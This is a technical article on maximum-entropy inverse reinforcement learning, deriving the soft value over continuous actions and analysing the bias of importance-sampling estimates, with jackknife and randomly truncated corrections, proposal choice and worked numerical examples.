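# Estimating the soft value over continuous actions in maximum-entropy reward learning

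## The soft value and its role in reward learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from examples of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Writing the reward is often the hard part. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that even putting a peg into a hole has a non-trivial reward when the robot works from camera images, whereas people can readily demonstrate walking or driving. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of, a Google Maps model with 360 million reward parameters that its developers fitted to 110 million trips.

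Maximum-entropy reward learning, a popular form of the method, assumes that the expert takes better actions with exponentially higher probability. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so each state needs a normalising constant. The soft value of the state is the logarithm of this constant, up to a scale factor. The constant is a short sum when there are only a few actions, such as the roads a driver can take at a junction, but for continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot arm, it is an integral that usually has no closed form.

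### The model of the expert

The setting is a Markov decision process. At time t the agent takes an action a_t in state s_t and receives a reward r(s_t, a_t), and the environment moves to a new state drawn from a transition distribution P. For the robot arm, the state might hold joint angles and velocities, and the action one real number per joint. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability density of each action in each state, and a trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions. Demonstrations are trajectories recorded from an expert. They contain no rewards, so the learner picks a family of rewards r_θ, often a neural network with weights θ, and looks for the θ that makes the recorded actions likely.

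Learning a reward from an expert's actions requires a rule that turns rewards into action probabilities. If the rule assumed that the expert always acts optimally, a single mistake would rule out the correct reward. The maximum-entropy model instead supposes that the expert maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + α H(π(·|s)). Here H is the entropy of the policy, −∫ π(a|s) log π(a|s) da, which is larger when the policy spreads its actions more widely. The temperature α sets the weight on entropy; when α is small, the expert strongly prefers the best actions.

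The justification for the entropy term is partly practical. When the reward is linear in a fixed set of features, the model follows from choosing the most random policy whose average features match the expert's. Gleave and Toyer concede that this argument does not hold for non-linear rewards, though the method still appears to work well. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, call maximum entropy a postulate when the reward does not arise from constraints on observed averages. For finite action sets, econometricians derive the same probabilities by assuming that the agent optimises exactly but receives random private shocks to the worth of each option. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with suitably scaled shocks, no data on states and actions can distinguish the two accounts.

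Two functions describe the expert's behaviour. The soft Q-function gives the worth of an action, and the soft value gives the worth of a state:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = α log ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/α) da

Here s′ is the next state. Together these lines form the soft Bellman equation, which Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, set out for continuous actions. The logarithm of an integral of exponentials looks arbitrary, but it follows from the entropy term. Fix a state and look for the density π that maximises

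∫ π(a) [Q(s,a) − α log π(a)] da

subject to π integrating to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives Q(s,a) − α log π(a) = constant. The best density is therefore proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), and dividing by its integral yields

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α), with Z(s) = ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/α) da.

This is the Boltzmann policy. The denominator Z(s) is its partition function, and V(s) = α log Z(s), which is why the literature calls V a log-partition function. Rearranging the policy shows that Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) equals V(s) for every action, so V(s) is the maximum value of the objective. V(s) both normalises the action probabilities and measures the reward and entropy the expert can expect from s onwards.

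An action whose Q exceeds another's by α is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. As α shrinks to zero, V(s) approaches the maximum of Q over actions, and the soft Bellman equation becomes the ordinary one. Multiplying the reward and α by the same factor leaves the policy unchanged, so we cannot infer their scales separately from demonstrations. For this reason, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows convention and sets the temperature α to 1.

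For γ below 1, the equation has a unique bounded solution. Kang proves this for finite action sets by showing that each application of the right-hand side multiplies the largest gap between two candidate Q-functions by at most γ. Haarnoja and colleagues prove convergence for continuous actions by assuming that Q is bounded and the integral is finite. Both assumptions can hold only if the set of actions has finite volume, because a bounded Q over an infinite volume makes the integral infinite. If the volume is infinite, Q must fall toward minus infinity for extreme actions to keep the integral finite.

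### The likelihood and its gradient

Under the Boltzmann policy, the log-probability of a demonstrated action is (Q(s,a) − V(s))/α. Gleave and Toyer weight the action at time t by γ^t and average over the distribution D of demonstrations. The terms for the transition probabilities do not involve θ, so apart from a constant the log-likelihood is

L(θ) = (1/α) E_D[ Σ γ^t (Q_θ(s_t,a_t) − V_θ(s_t)) ].

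Now replace Q by the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The value of s_1 then appears with a plus sign at time 0 and a minus sign at time 1, and the same happens at every later step. Only the start survives:

L(θ) = (1/α) { E_D[ Σ γ^t r_θ(s_t,a_t) ] − E[V_θ(s_0)] }.

The cancellation requires next states in the demonstrations to follow P on average, which holds only approximately in a finite dataset with random transitions. For γ below 1, L is a discounted likelihood that gives later actions less weight, and it matches the ordinary likelihood only at γ = 1.

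The V(s_0) term in the formula stops a learner from increasing L indefinitely by adding a constant to the reward everywhere. Doing so raises V(s_0) by exactly as much as the demonstrated return, so L does not change.

To climb L, the learner needs its derivative with respect to θ. The demonstrated return is easy, since differentiation passes inside the average. For the soft value, differentiate the logarithm:

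∇V(s) = α ∇Z(s) / Z(s) = ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/α) ∇Q(s,a) da / ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/α) da.

The ratio of exponentials is the Boltzmann policy, so ∇V(s) is the average of ∇Q(s,a) over actions drawn from that policy. But ∇Q(s,a) is ∇r(s,a) plus γ times the expected ∇V of the next state. Substituting repeatedly turns ∇V(s_0) into an average along whole trajectories, and the reward gradient is

∇L(θ) = (1/α) { E_D[ Σ γ^t ∇r_θ(s_t,a_t) ] − E_π[ Σ γ^t ∇r_θ(s_t,a_t) ] }.

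The demonstration average raises the reward of what the expert did. The model average, which comes entirely from differentiating the log-partition function, lowers the reward of what the Boltzmann policy would do under the current reward. Learning stops when the two averages are equal, which for a reward linear in features means that the policy's average discounted features equal the expert's.

The demonstration average can be computed from the dataset alone, but the model average requires samples from a policy whose density involves V, and V depends on the reward at every state the policy might later reach. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that each exact gradient step therefore requires solving a complete maximum-entropy reinforcement learning problem. Guided cost learning, an influential shortcut, instead estimates the model average from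 reweighted trajectories.

### Partition functions over actions and over trajectories

The term "partition function" has two uses in this literature. Z(s) normalises the actions in one state. Work that models whole trajectories has a single normaliser for all of them. Take a fixed start state, a horizon of T steps, no discount and deterministic dynamics, so that a sequence of actions settles every later state. The probability density of a trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward over α, and the normaliser is

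Z_traj(s_0) = ∫ … ∫ exp( [r(s_0,a_0) + … + r(s_{T−1},a_{T−1})] / α ) da_0 … da_{T−1}.

Integrate over the last action first. At the last step Q is simply the reward, so this integral equals exp(V(s_{T−1})/α). Multiplying it by the exponential of the previous reward gives exp(Q(s_{T−2},a_{T−2})/α), because with deterministic dynamics the previous action leads to just one state. Integrating over that action gives exp(V(s_{T−2})/α), and so on back to the start. Hence

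α log Z_traj(s_0) = V(s_0),

where V counts only the steps that remain. If the start state is random, Dai and Du show that the overall normaliser is the average of exp(V(s_0)/α) over start states.

The two quantities agree here, but they pose different computational problems. For an arm with 7 joints and a horizon of 100 steps, Z_traj is a single integral over 700 variables, while Z(s) is an integral over only 7 variables that the learner must compute again for every state where it evaluates V.

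The identity fails with a discount because the first step of the recursion then contains exp(γV(s_1)/α). This is Z(s_1) raised to the power γ, and a power of an integral is no longer an integral over trajectories. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives another explanation: discounting is equivalent to a probability 1 − γ, at each step, of moving to a terminal state with no further reward, so a discounted problem has random dynamics.

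When dynamics are random, the trajectory model multiplies the exponential of total reward by the probability of the transitions. Integrating backwards in time now produces

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)]

in place of r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]. The log of an average exponential is never smaller than the average, so α log Z_traj(s_0) is at least V(s_0) and usually exceeds it. The gap can be enormous. Gleave and Toyer consider a shortcut that leads to a reward of 1 or a reward of −100 with equal probability. Its expected reward is −49.5. At α = 1 the trajectory model instead gives it a worth of log(½e + ½e^(−100)), or about 0.31, as though the agent could buy the good outcome for log 2.

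Levine attributes the error to the trajectory model's implicit assumption that the agent can alter the dynamics, subject to a penalty. Holding the transitions at P and varying only the policy restores the soft Bellman equation. Blumenthal and colleagues describe the result geometrically. The trajectory distribution may be one that no policy can produce, and the maximum-entropy policy is the one whose trajectories come closest to it in KL divergence (the average log ratio of two densities, here averaged under the policy). Reward learning on this corrected basis is called maximum causal entropy. It uses the reward gradient derived above, which remains valid with random dynamics, provided that the model average comes from running the Boltzmann policy in the real environment.

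### Why the integral is hard

With five discrete actions, Z(s) can be computed exactly from five evaluations of Q. At α = 1, Kang's bounds place V(s) between the largest Q and the largest Q plus the logarithm of the number of actions, so approximating V(s) by the largest Q gives an error of at most that logarithm.

When actions are continuous, a neural network can evaluate Q at any given action but provides no formula for the area under exp(Q/α), which determines V(s). Knowing the maximum of Q is not enough to find this area either, because a tall, narrow peak may contribute less than a low, broad one. V(s) can therefore lie above or below the maximum of Q by any amount.

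In one or two dimensions, the obvious way to estimate V is to evaluate Q on a grid of actions. With 10 points per joint, the 7-joint arm needs 10 million evaluations for a single state. Training requires V at many states, and again after each update, since the update changes Q. Rawat and Rust cite a lower bound for decision problems with continuous variables, under which the number of operations needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of state and action variables, whatever the algorithm. But estimating V can take far less computation when Q has a convenient shape.

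Haarnoja and colleagues replace the grid with random actions, using importance sampling to write the integral as an average under a distribution the user chooses. They therefore don't need to cover every cell, but Blumenthal and colleagues warn that estimates of the integral can become highly variable as the action dimension grows.

### A case with a known answer

A one-state problem with a one-dimensional action makes these quantities concrete. Let α = 1 and Q(a) = −a²/2. The integral of exp(−a²/2) over the real line is √(2π) ≈ 2.507, so

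V = ½ log 2π ≈ 0.919,

and the Boltzmann policy is the standard normal distribution. The maximum of Q is 0, so V lies above it. A sharper peak reverses the order: for Q(a) = −100a²/2, V is about −1.384. The identity between V and expected reward plus entropy provides a check on the original case. Under a standard normal the average of −a²/2 is −0.5, the entropy is ½ log(2πe) ≈ 1.419, and they add up to 0.919.

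In d dimensions, with Q(a) equal to minus half the sum of the squared coordinates, the integral factorises, so V is d times 0.919. For d = 10, V is 9.19 and the partition function is about 9,800.

The reward gradient is just as easy to verify. Suppose the problem ends after one action, so that Q equals r. The learner fits r_θ(a) = −θa²/2, where the unknown θ > 0 sets how steeply the reward falls. Then V = ½ log(2π/θ). If the demonstrated actions have mean square m, the demonstration average of the derivative of r_θ with respect to θ is −m/2. The Boltzmann policy is a normal distribution with variance 1/θ, so the model average is −1/(2θ). The gradient is their difference, 1/(2θ) − m/2, in which V contributes the term 1/(2θ). The gradient vanishes at θ = 1/m, so the learner recovers the steepness from the spread of the expert's actions.

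The value 0.919 depends on the units of the action. If a is a distance in metres and we convert it to centimetres as b = 100a, the Q of each physical action is unchanged, but the range of integration is stretched by a factor of 100, so V rises by log 100 ≈ 4.605 to 5.524. In general, multiplying d action coordinates by a factor c adds αd log c to V. The density of the Boltzmann policy is divided by c^d, so the probability of any set of physical actions stays the same.

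The constant accumulates over many steps. In a problem that never ends, it adds αd log c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state and does not change behaviour. When episodes can end early, with a value of zero afterwards, the constant is added more times in longer episodes, so a change of units can alter what the modelled expert prefers.

With a non-linear transformation, the correction varies with the action. Many controllers pass an unbounded number through tanh to get a bounded command. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares measuring entropy before and after this step, and includes the logarithm of the transformation's derivative in the soft rewards only when entropy is measured after it.

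Using a fixed reference distribution over actions removes the soft value's dependence on units. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) does this by replacing da in the integral with a probability distribution μ(da). The soft value then never exceeds the maximum of Q. If μ is uniform over a box of volume B, this version equals the ordinary V minus α log B, so comparing soft values from two implementations requires knowing which measure each one uses.

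## Estimating the action integral from samples

Importance sampling turns the action integral into an average. Choose a proposal, a probability density q(a|s) that is easy to sample from and to evaluate, and multiply and divide the integrand by it:

Z(s) = ∫ q(a|s) · [exp(Q(s,a)/α) / q(a|s)] da = E_q[w(a)], with w(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / q(a|s).

The ratio w(a) is the importance weight of the action. It makes up for the proposal's habits: an action that q produces too rarely gets a large weight, and one that q produces too often gets a small weight. Taking the logarithm gives the form in which Haarnoja and colleagues state the soft value, V(s) = α log E_q[w(a)]. This is exact for any q that is positive everywhere. The approximation comes from replacing the expectation with the average over M sampled actions:

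V̂(s) = α log [ (1/M) Σ w(a_i) ].

This is the plug-in estimate of V(s).

### The procedure for one state

1. Draw M actions a_1, …, a_M from q and record log q(a_i|s) for each.
2. Evaluate Q at each action and compute the log weight ℓ_i = Q(s,a_i)/α − log q(a_i|s).
3. Find the largest log weight, ℓ_max, and subtract it from all of them.
4. Exponentiate the differences and average the results.
5. Take the logarithm of the average, add ℓ_max back, and multiply by α.

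Steps 3 and 5 cancel algebraically, but they prevent numerical failure. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(x) overflows once x passes about 88, and at α = 0.01 a Q of 1 gives an exponent of 100. After the subtraction, the largest term is exactly 1, so the sum cannot overflow or round to zero.

The one-dimensional problem with Q(a) = −a²/2 and α = 1 has a known answer, V = 0.919. A normal proposal with mean 1 and variance 1 has the right shape but the wrong mean, and the log weight simplifies to 1.419 − a. If the four sampled actions are −0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.1, their log weights are 1.719, 0.819, 0.219 and −0.681. Subtracting the largest and exponentiating gives 1, 0.407, 0.223 and 0.091, whose average is 0.430. The logarithm of 0.430 is −0.844, and adding back 1.719 gives V̂ = 0.875.

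Haarnoja and colleagues' soft Q-learning algorithm runs this calculation in every update. It takes a batch of 64 stored transitions, draws M actions for each next state s′, and computes V̂(s′) with a delayed copy of the Q network. It then moves Q(s,a) toward r + γV̂(s′) by reducing the squared difference. Each update therefore needs 64 × M evaluations of Q for the soft values alone, and any systematic error in V̂ passes into the Q-function.

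### Why the estimate is too low on average

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z because each weight has expectation Z. Taking the logarithm introduces a downward bias because the logarithm is concave. An average weight below Z by some amount lowers the logarithm more than one above Z by the same amount raises it. Jensen's inequality generalizes this argument and gives E[V̂] ≤ V, with equality only if the average weight never varies.

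Equality holds if q is the Boltzmann policy itself, because every weight then equals Z(s) and a single sample gives V exactly. Haarnoja and colleagues rely on this when they say that sampling from the current policy gives an unbiased estimate of the soft value. But their sampler is a neural network trained to approximate the Boltzmann policy, so in practice the weights vary and the estimate is biased.

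More samples never make the bias worse. Leaving out each of the M weights in turn gives M averages of M − 1 weights, and the mean of these averages is the full average. Since the logarithm is concave, V̂ from all M weights is at least as large as the mean of the M leave-one-out estimates, each of which has the same expectation as an estimate from M − 1 samples. *SUMO* (Luo, Beatson et al., 2020) uses this property for models whose likelihood is an integral of the same kind.

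For a given proposal q, the bias of the plug-in estimate is therefore largest at M = 1. The single-sample estimate is Q(s,a) − α log q(a|s), and its average is the expected Q under q plus α times the entropy of q. This average is below V by α times the KL divergence from q to the Boltzmann policy.

### The size of the bias

For larger M, write the average weight as Z(1 + ε), where ε is its relative error. The mean of ε is zero and its variance is Var(w)/(MZ²). Then V̂ = V + α log(1 + ε), and for small ε the logarithm is close to ε − ε²/2. Taking expectations removes the first term and leaves

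E[V̂] − V ≈ −α Var(w) / (2MZ²).

The bias thus depends on the relative variance of the weights, Var(w)/Z², and halves when M doubles. The standard deviation of V̂ is approximately α√(Var(w)/(MZ²)), so M must quadruple to halve it.

The running example shows when the formula is reliable. Let the proposal be N(δ,1), the normal distribution with mean δ and variance 1. If we write a = δ + z, where z is a standard normal variable, then w = Z exp(−δz − δ²/2), so the weights are lognormal with relative variance exp(δ²) − 1. The bias is exactly −δ²/2 for M = 1, and for M = 2 it reduces to a one-dimensional integral that is easy to compute numerically.

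| Quantity | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative variance of the weights | 1.72 | 53.6 |
| Bias at M = 1 (exact) | −0.5 | −2 |
| Bias at M = 2 (numerical) | −0.29 | −1.36 |
| Formula at M = 2 | −0.43 | −13.4 |
| Formula at M = 10 | −0.086 | −2.7 |

With δ = 1, the formula overstates the bias at M = 2 but gives the right order of magnitude. At M = 10 it gives −0.086, about a tenth of V. A single estimate has a standard deviation near 0.41, so the bias would not be noticeable in one state. The bias still matters because its sign is constant, so it does not average out over many states and updates as noise tends to.

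With δ = 2 and M = 10, the formula gives −2.7, which is impossible because the size of the bias cannot exceed 2, its value at M = 1. The formula stays within this limit from M = 14 onward but can still be inaccurate. The next term in the expansion is proportional to 1/M² and depends on the skewness of the weights. For δ = 2, it is at least as large as the leading term until M reaches about 1,900. Most samples have small weights, and the average depends on rare actions with very large weights.

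The formula fails when the variance of the weights is infinite, which happens when the proposal's tails are too thin. In the example, a proposal correctly centred at 0 has infinite weight variance whenever its variance is 0.5 or less. At a variance of 0.4, the formula predicts an infinite bias, although the true bias is only −0.16 at M = 1 and smaller in magnitude for larger M. So a very large value from the formula is a sign that the expansion is no longer valid, and we should not use it to measure the error.

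A proposal that starts out good can also become bad as the learner changes the reward, since each change moves the Boltzmann policy. Statisticians met the same problem with a 1992 method that maximises a likelihood by estimating its normaliser with importance sampling. Park and Haran (2018), in *Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions*, note that this method needs a starting value reasonably close to the maximum-likelihood estimate.

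### Averages under the Boltzmann policy

Reward learning also needs averages under the Boltzmann policy, such as the average of ∇Q that makes up the derivative of V. For any function f of the action, the same samples give the self-normalised estimate

E_π[f] ≈ Σ w(a_i) f(a_i) / Σ w(a_i).

The numerator estimates MZ times the average we want and the denominator estimates MZ, so the unknown Z cancels. Any constant factor in q also cancels, so we need to know q only up to that factor. The plug-in estimate V̂ requires the factor, because multiplying every weight by c adds α log c to V̂.

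If we hold the sampled actions and the proposal fixed and differentiate the plug-in estimate V̂ with respect to the parameters of Q, we get Σ w(a_i) ∇Q(s,a_i) / Σ w(a_i), which is the self-normalised importance sampling estimate of the gradient. A program that differentiates V̂ automatically therefore uses this estimate.

This estimate is biased too, because the expectation of a ratio is not the ratio of the expectations. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, derive a bias of order 1/M by expanding the ratio, and note that it is worst with few samples or heavy-tailed weights. Writing μ for the true average of f, the leading term is

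−E_q[ w² (f − μ) ] / (MZ²).

In the example with f(a) = a, the true average under the Boltzmann policy is 0. The leading bias is δ exp(δ²)/M, or 0.27 for δ = 1 and M = 10, which shifts the estimate toward the proposal's mean of 1. At M = 1, the single weight cancels, so the expected estimate is the uncorrected average of f under the proposal, which is 1.

### Reducing the bias

Increasing the number of samples, M, is the simplest way to reduce the bias, and hardware that evaluates Q on many actions in parallel makes this fast up to a point. For δ = 1, the formula gives a bias of −0.01 with 86 samples. With the soft Q-learning batch of 64 transitions, that means about 5,500 evaluations of Q per update. The number of samples needed rises steeply with the number of action dimensions. If the proposal is off by 1 in each of seven independent coordinates, the relative variance is exp(7) − 1, or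 about 1,100, and by the formula the same bias requires roughly 55,000 samples per state.

**The jackknife.** This correction estimates the bias from the samples already drawn. Let V̂_−i be the plug-in estimate without sample i. The corrected estimate is

Ṽ = M V̂ − ((M − 1)/M) Σ V̂_−i.

Suppose the bias of V̂ is c/M plus terms of order 1/M². Multiplying V̂ by M makes the leading bias term c. Each leave-one-out estimate uses M − 1 samples, so multiplying their mean by M − 1 also makes its leading bias term c. Subtracting the second product from the first cancels these terms and leaves a bias of order 1/M². The correction requires M extra logarithms but no new evaluations of Q.

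For the four actions used earlier, leaving out each in turn gives 0.292, 0.893, 1.024 and 1.109, which add up to 3.318. The corrected estimate is 4 × 0.875 − ¾ × 3.318 = 1.012. The true value is 0.919, so the correction overshoots and makes this estimate slightly worse. The correction helps only on average. At M = 2, the jackknife reduces the bias from −0.29 to −0.08 when δ = 1, but only from −1.36 to −0.72 when δ = 2.

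The leave-one-out estimates use only the weights of the actions sampled from q. If all M actions fall outside a region where Q is high, their weights may be nearly equal. The correction is then near zero even though V̂ is far too low.

**Randomly truncated series.** It is possible to remove the bias altogether. Let V̂_k be the plug-in estimate from the first k samples. As k grows, its expectation approaches V, so

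V = E[V̂_1] + E[V̂_2 − V̂_1] + E[V̂_3 − V̂_2] + …

Computing infinitely many terms is impossible, but Luo and colleagues draw a random stopping point K and use

V̂_1 + Σ_{k=1}^{K} (V̂_{k+1} − V̂_k) / P(K ≥ k).

The k-th difference enters the sum with probability P(K ≥ k), and dividing by that probability compensates for the times it is left out. The result has expectation V for any distribution of K that gives every length positive probability, provided the series converges absolutely.

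Suppose P(K ≥ k) = 1/k, we draw K = 2, and the sampled actions are 0.6, 1.2 and −0.3, in that order. The successive plug-in estimates are 0.819, 0.563 and 1.109. The first difference, −0.256, counts once and the second, 0.545, counts twice, so the unbiased estimate is 0.819 − 0.256 + 1.091 = 1.654. The ordinary plug-in estimator gives 1.109 from the same three actions. It is biased but much less noisy.

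The variance can be far worse than this. Luo and colleagues show that their bound on the squared differences falls as 1/k². If the probability of reaching term k is 1/k, this bound does not guarantee a finite variance, and the expected number of terms is already infinite. A distribution with a provably finite variance would need even longer runs. Their practical version uses 1/k up to about 80 terms and then cuts the probability by a tenth at each step. It needs about five terms on average but has no guarantee of finite variance. In their experiments, training still converged, and the models reached better test likelihoods than models trained with the ordinary estimate using the same average amount of computation.

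Accepting this noise is most justified when an optimiser can exploit the bias. Luo and colleagues warn that model parameters can always be chosen to make the bias of a lower-bound estimate grow without limit. Reward learning is exposed to this problem because V(s_0) enters the log-likelihood with a minus sign, so lowering V̂ raises the estimated log-likelihood whether or not V falls.

For ordinary use, the jackknife is the better first choice because it adds almost no computation and its failures are milder. Neither correction replaces a good proposal distribution, which directly reduces the variance of the weights.

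### Measurements from language models

Three recent studies of language models report how much the accuracy of a sampled normaliser matters. In these studies, a sample is a complete response to a prompt rather than a continuous action, and the normaliser is an average over responses that a model generates.

In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a model to match a target that contains the log of the average of exp(reward/β), where β is the temperature. They estimate this average from N responses of a fixed reference model. If every exponentiated reward is at least some positive number b, they show that the estimate of the log is too low on average by at most σ²/(2Nb²), where σ² is the variance of the exponentiated rewards. This is the leading-bias formula with b in place of Z, and it holds for any N. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so b = 1. In the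 running example, the weights can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no such b exists and the bound does not apply.

They also varied N while holding the training records and the number of updates fixed. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.4% with 8 reference responses to 45.3% with 32. Part of this gain may come from lower noise rather than lower bias, because the method computes each prompt's normaliser once, then freezes it, so a bad draw persists throughout training. Extra samples also leave less computation for other uses. With a fixed budget of 40 responses per prompt, using 24 for the normaliser and 16 for training worked better than using 32 and 8.

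A jackknife ablation by Sabbaghi and colleagues suggests that the bias can do harm without showing up during training. Their method is meant to train safety behaviour that survives later fine-tuning, and its objective contains the log of an average exponential over groups of 8 responses. The training curves looked alike with and without the jackknife, but after later fine-tuning the harmfulness score rose more for the model trained without it.

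Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, found no clear gain from a more accurate normaliser. They trained a model to write formal mathematical proofs, and compared a normaliser estimated from the 4 responses generated during each update with one computed in advance from 128 responses of the original model. Their normaliser, Z, is the probability that the original model's response passes a proof checker. They use Z itself, not its logarithm, so the bias formula for V does not apply directly. They also keep the estimate of Z above a small minimum and cap the training signal computed from it, which limits the effect of a poor estimate. The result is therefore only weak evidence that 4 samples would be enough for a soft value over continuous actions, where a single weight can be thousands of times larger than the rest.

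## Choosing where to sample actions and detecting a bad choice

The proposal determines how much the importance weights vary, and therefore how many samples the plug-in estimate needs. In a ten-dimensional problem, the estimate may need a few dozen samples with one reasonable-looking proposal and several thousand with another. The best proposal is easy to write down, but we cannot use it directly. A bad proposal can produce weights that show no sign of a problem.

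### The best proposal

The plug-in estimate is exact when the proposal q is the Boltzmann policy, because every weight then equals Z. No other proposal has this property, because the weights are equal only if q is proportional to exp(Q/α), and the Boltzmann policy is the only such density. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) gives the same rule for whole trajectories, where the best sampling density is proportional to the exponential of the total reward.

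The rule is circular because computing a weight requires the density of the sampled action, and the density of the Boltzmann policy, exp(Q/α)/Z, contains the unknown Z. Leaving Z out makes every weight 1 and the estimate 0, whatever Q is. Drawing the samples is easier because Markov chain methods can do it without Z. They take many small random steps that favour actions with high Q, but they don't provide the densities of the actions they return.

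The unbiased estimate that Haarnoja and colleagues expect from the current policy requires a density from which V could already be computed. Their appendix describes a more practical method, which computes the density of actions from their sampling network. The network turns random noise into an action, and the density of the action is the density of the noise divided by the absolute determinant of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the action with respect to the noise. The formula works only if the noise has as many dimensions as the action and the Jacobian is invertible. Early in training the Jacobian usually is not invertible, so they suggest sampling actions uniformly at first and switching to the network later. They used 50 actions per state to compute the soft value.

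In a third-party copy of softlearning, a library that includes the algorithm, the file *nmi-val / softlearning / algorithms / sql.py* always draws the next-state actions uniformly between −1 and 1. This copy may differ from the code used for the published experiments.

### The number of samples a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that importance sampling needs about exp(L) samples, where L is the KL divergence from the target to the proposal. For the soft value the target is the Boltzmann policy π, so

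L = E_π[ log π(a|s) − log q(a|s) ],

measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The average runs over actions from π. L is therefore large when q gives low density to actions that the Boltzmann policy often takes. The KL divergence in the other order averages over q, and it can be small even when q misses half of the good actions.

Call log π(a|s) − log q(a|s) the log ratio of an action. With exp(L + t) samples, the expected relative error of the estimate of Z is at most

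e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log ratio > L + t/2),

where P refers to actions drawn from π. With only exp(L − t) samples, the probability that the estimate reaches even a fraction c of Z is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(log ratio ≤ L − t/2) / c.

Both bounds are useful when the log ratio stays close to L, its average. Chatterjee and Diaconis find this common in large systems, where the log ratio is a sum of many small contributions. The second bound also implies that V̂ usually falls below V when the sample is too small.

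In the ten-dimensional version of the running example, suppose we draw 50 actions, the number used in soft Q-learning, from a uniform proposal on [−5,5] in each coordinate. For this proposal, L is about 8.8, so exp(L) is about 6,900. The second bound implies that the estimate of Z is below half its true value at least 64% of the time. In those cases, V̂ is too low by 0.69 or more.

The older criterion uses the variance of the weights. If we divide each weight by Z, so that the weights average 1, their average square is ∫ π(a)²/q(a) da. Subtracting 1 gives the relative variance, which is roughly the number of samples needed to bring the standard deviation of the average of the original weights down to about Z. For a standard normal target and a normal proposal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the integral is σ²/√(2σ² − 1) if σ² is greater than ½, and infinite otherwise. With d independent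 coordinates of this kind, the integral is the one-dimensional value raised to the power d.

| Proposal in each coordinate | L per dimension | exp(L), 10 dimensions | Average squared weight, 1 dimension | Average squared weight, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 2 | 0.32 | 24 | 1.51 | 62 |
| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 148 | 2.72 | 22,000 |
| Uniform on [−5,5] | 0.88 | 6,900 | 2.82 | 32,000 |
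| Normal, variance 0.4 | 0.29 | 19 | infinite | infinite |

(The uniform proposal ignores the target beyond ±5, which holds less than a millionth of the probability in each coordinate.)

The two criteria disagree most about the narrow normal proposal, which looks best by exp(L) and worst by variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that the sample size calculated from variance is often far larger than good performance requires. In their binomial example, the target and proposal are the distributions of the number of heads in N tosses of two different coins. With N = 100 and head probabilities of 0.7 for the target and 0.5 for the proposal, their formulas give about 3,700 samples by KL divergence and 2.8 million by variance. An infinite variance may come from events so rare that they almost never affect an estimate.

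Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, shows that the variance, when finite, gives a sharper lower limit on the sample size than the KL divergence does. For a target whose mean is 2 standard deviations from the proposal's, the running example's δ = 2, the limits are about 47 samples by variance and 5 by KL divergence. Below the variance limit, Sanz-Alonso proves that with probability at least one half, the sample misjudges either the normaliser Z or the average weight under the target, which equals the average squared weight under the proposal. A sample can therefore be large enough to estimate Z but too small to estimate the variance of the weights. The soft value depends only on Z, so despite the sharper variance limit, exp(L) is the better guide to whether an estimate is usable at all.

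It is a rough guide, because in ten dimensions the log ratios in the table have standard deviations between 1.7 and 3.4, which makes the thresholds uncertain by a factor of 5 to 30 in either direction. exp(L) also does not give the number of samples needed for a chosen precision. With seven coordinates each off by 1, exp(L) is 33, but according to the bias formula, bringing the bias down to 0.01 takes about 55,000 samples.

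In well-behaved problems the choice of criterion may not matter much. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, estimate the probabilities of rare events and find that KL divergence and relative standard deviation predict the same growth in sample size as the event becomes rarer, apart from constants. They also show that a proposal needs the right shape as well as the right centre. When a standard method moves a Gaussian proposal to the most likely point of the rare event, its relative error grows as the noise shrinks, but the error shrinks if the proposal also matches the target's shape around that point. The soft value poses a similar problem, since a proposal centred on the action with the highest Q also has to match how quickly Q falls off around it.

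### Dimension, temperature and horizon

When coordinates are independent, their KL divergences add, so exp(L) grows exponentially with the number of mismatched coordinates. According to Sanz-Alonso, higher-dimensional problems need more samples only because distributions tend to be further apart in larger spaces. If a proposal matches the Boltzmann policy in eight of ten coordinates, it needs only as many samples as it would for the other two alone.

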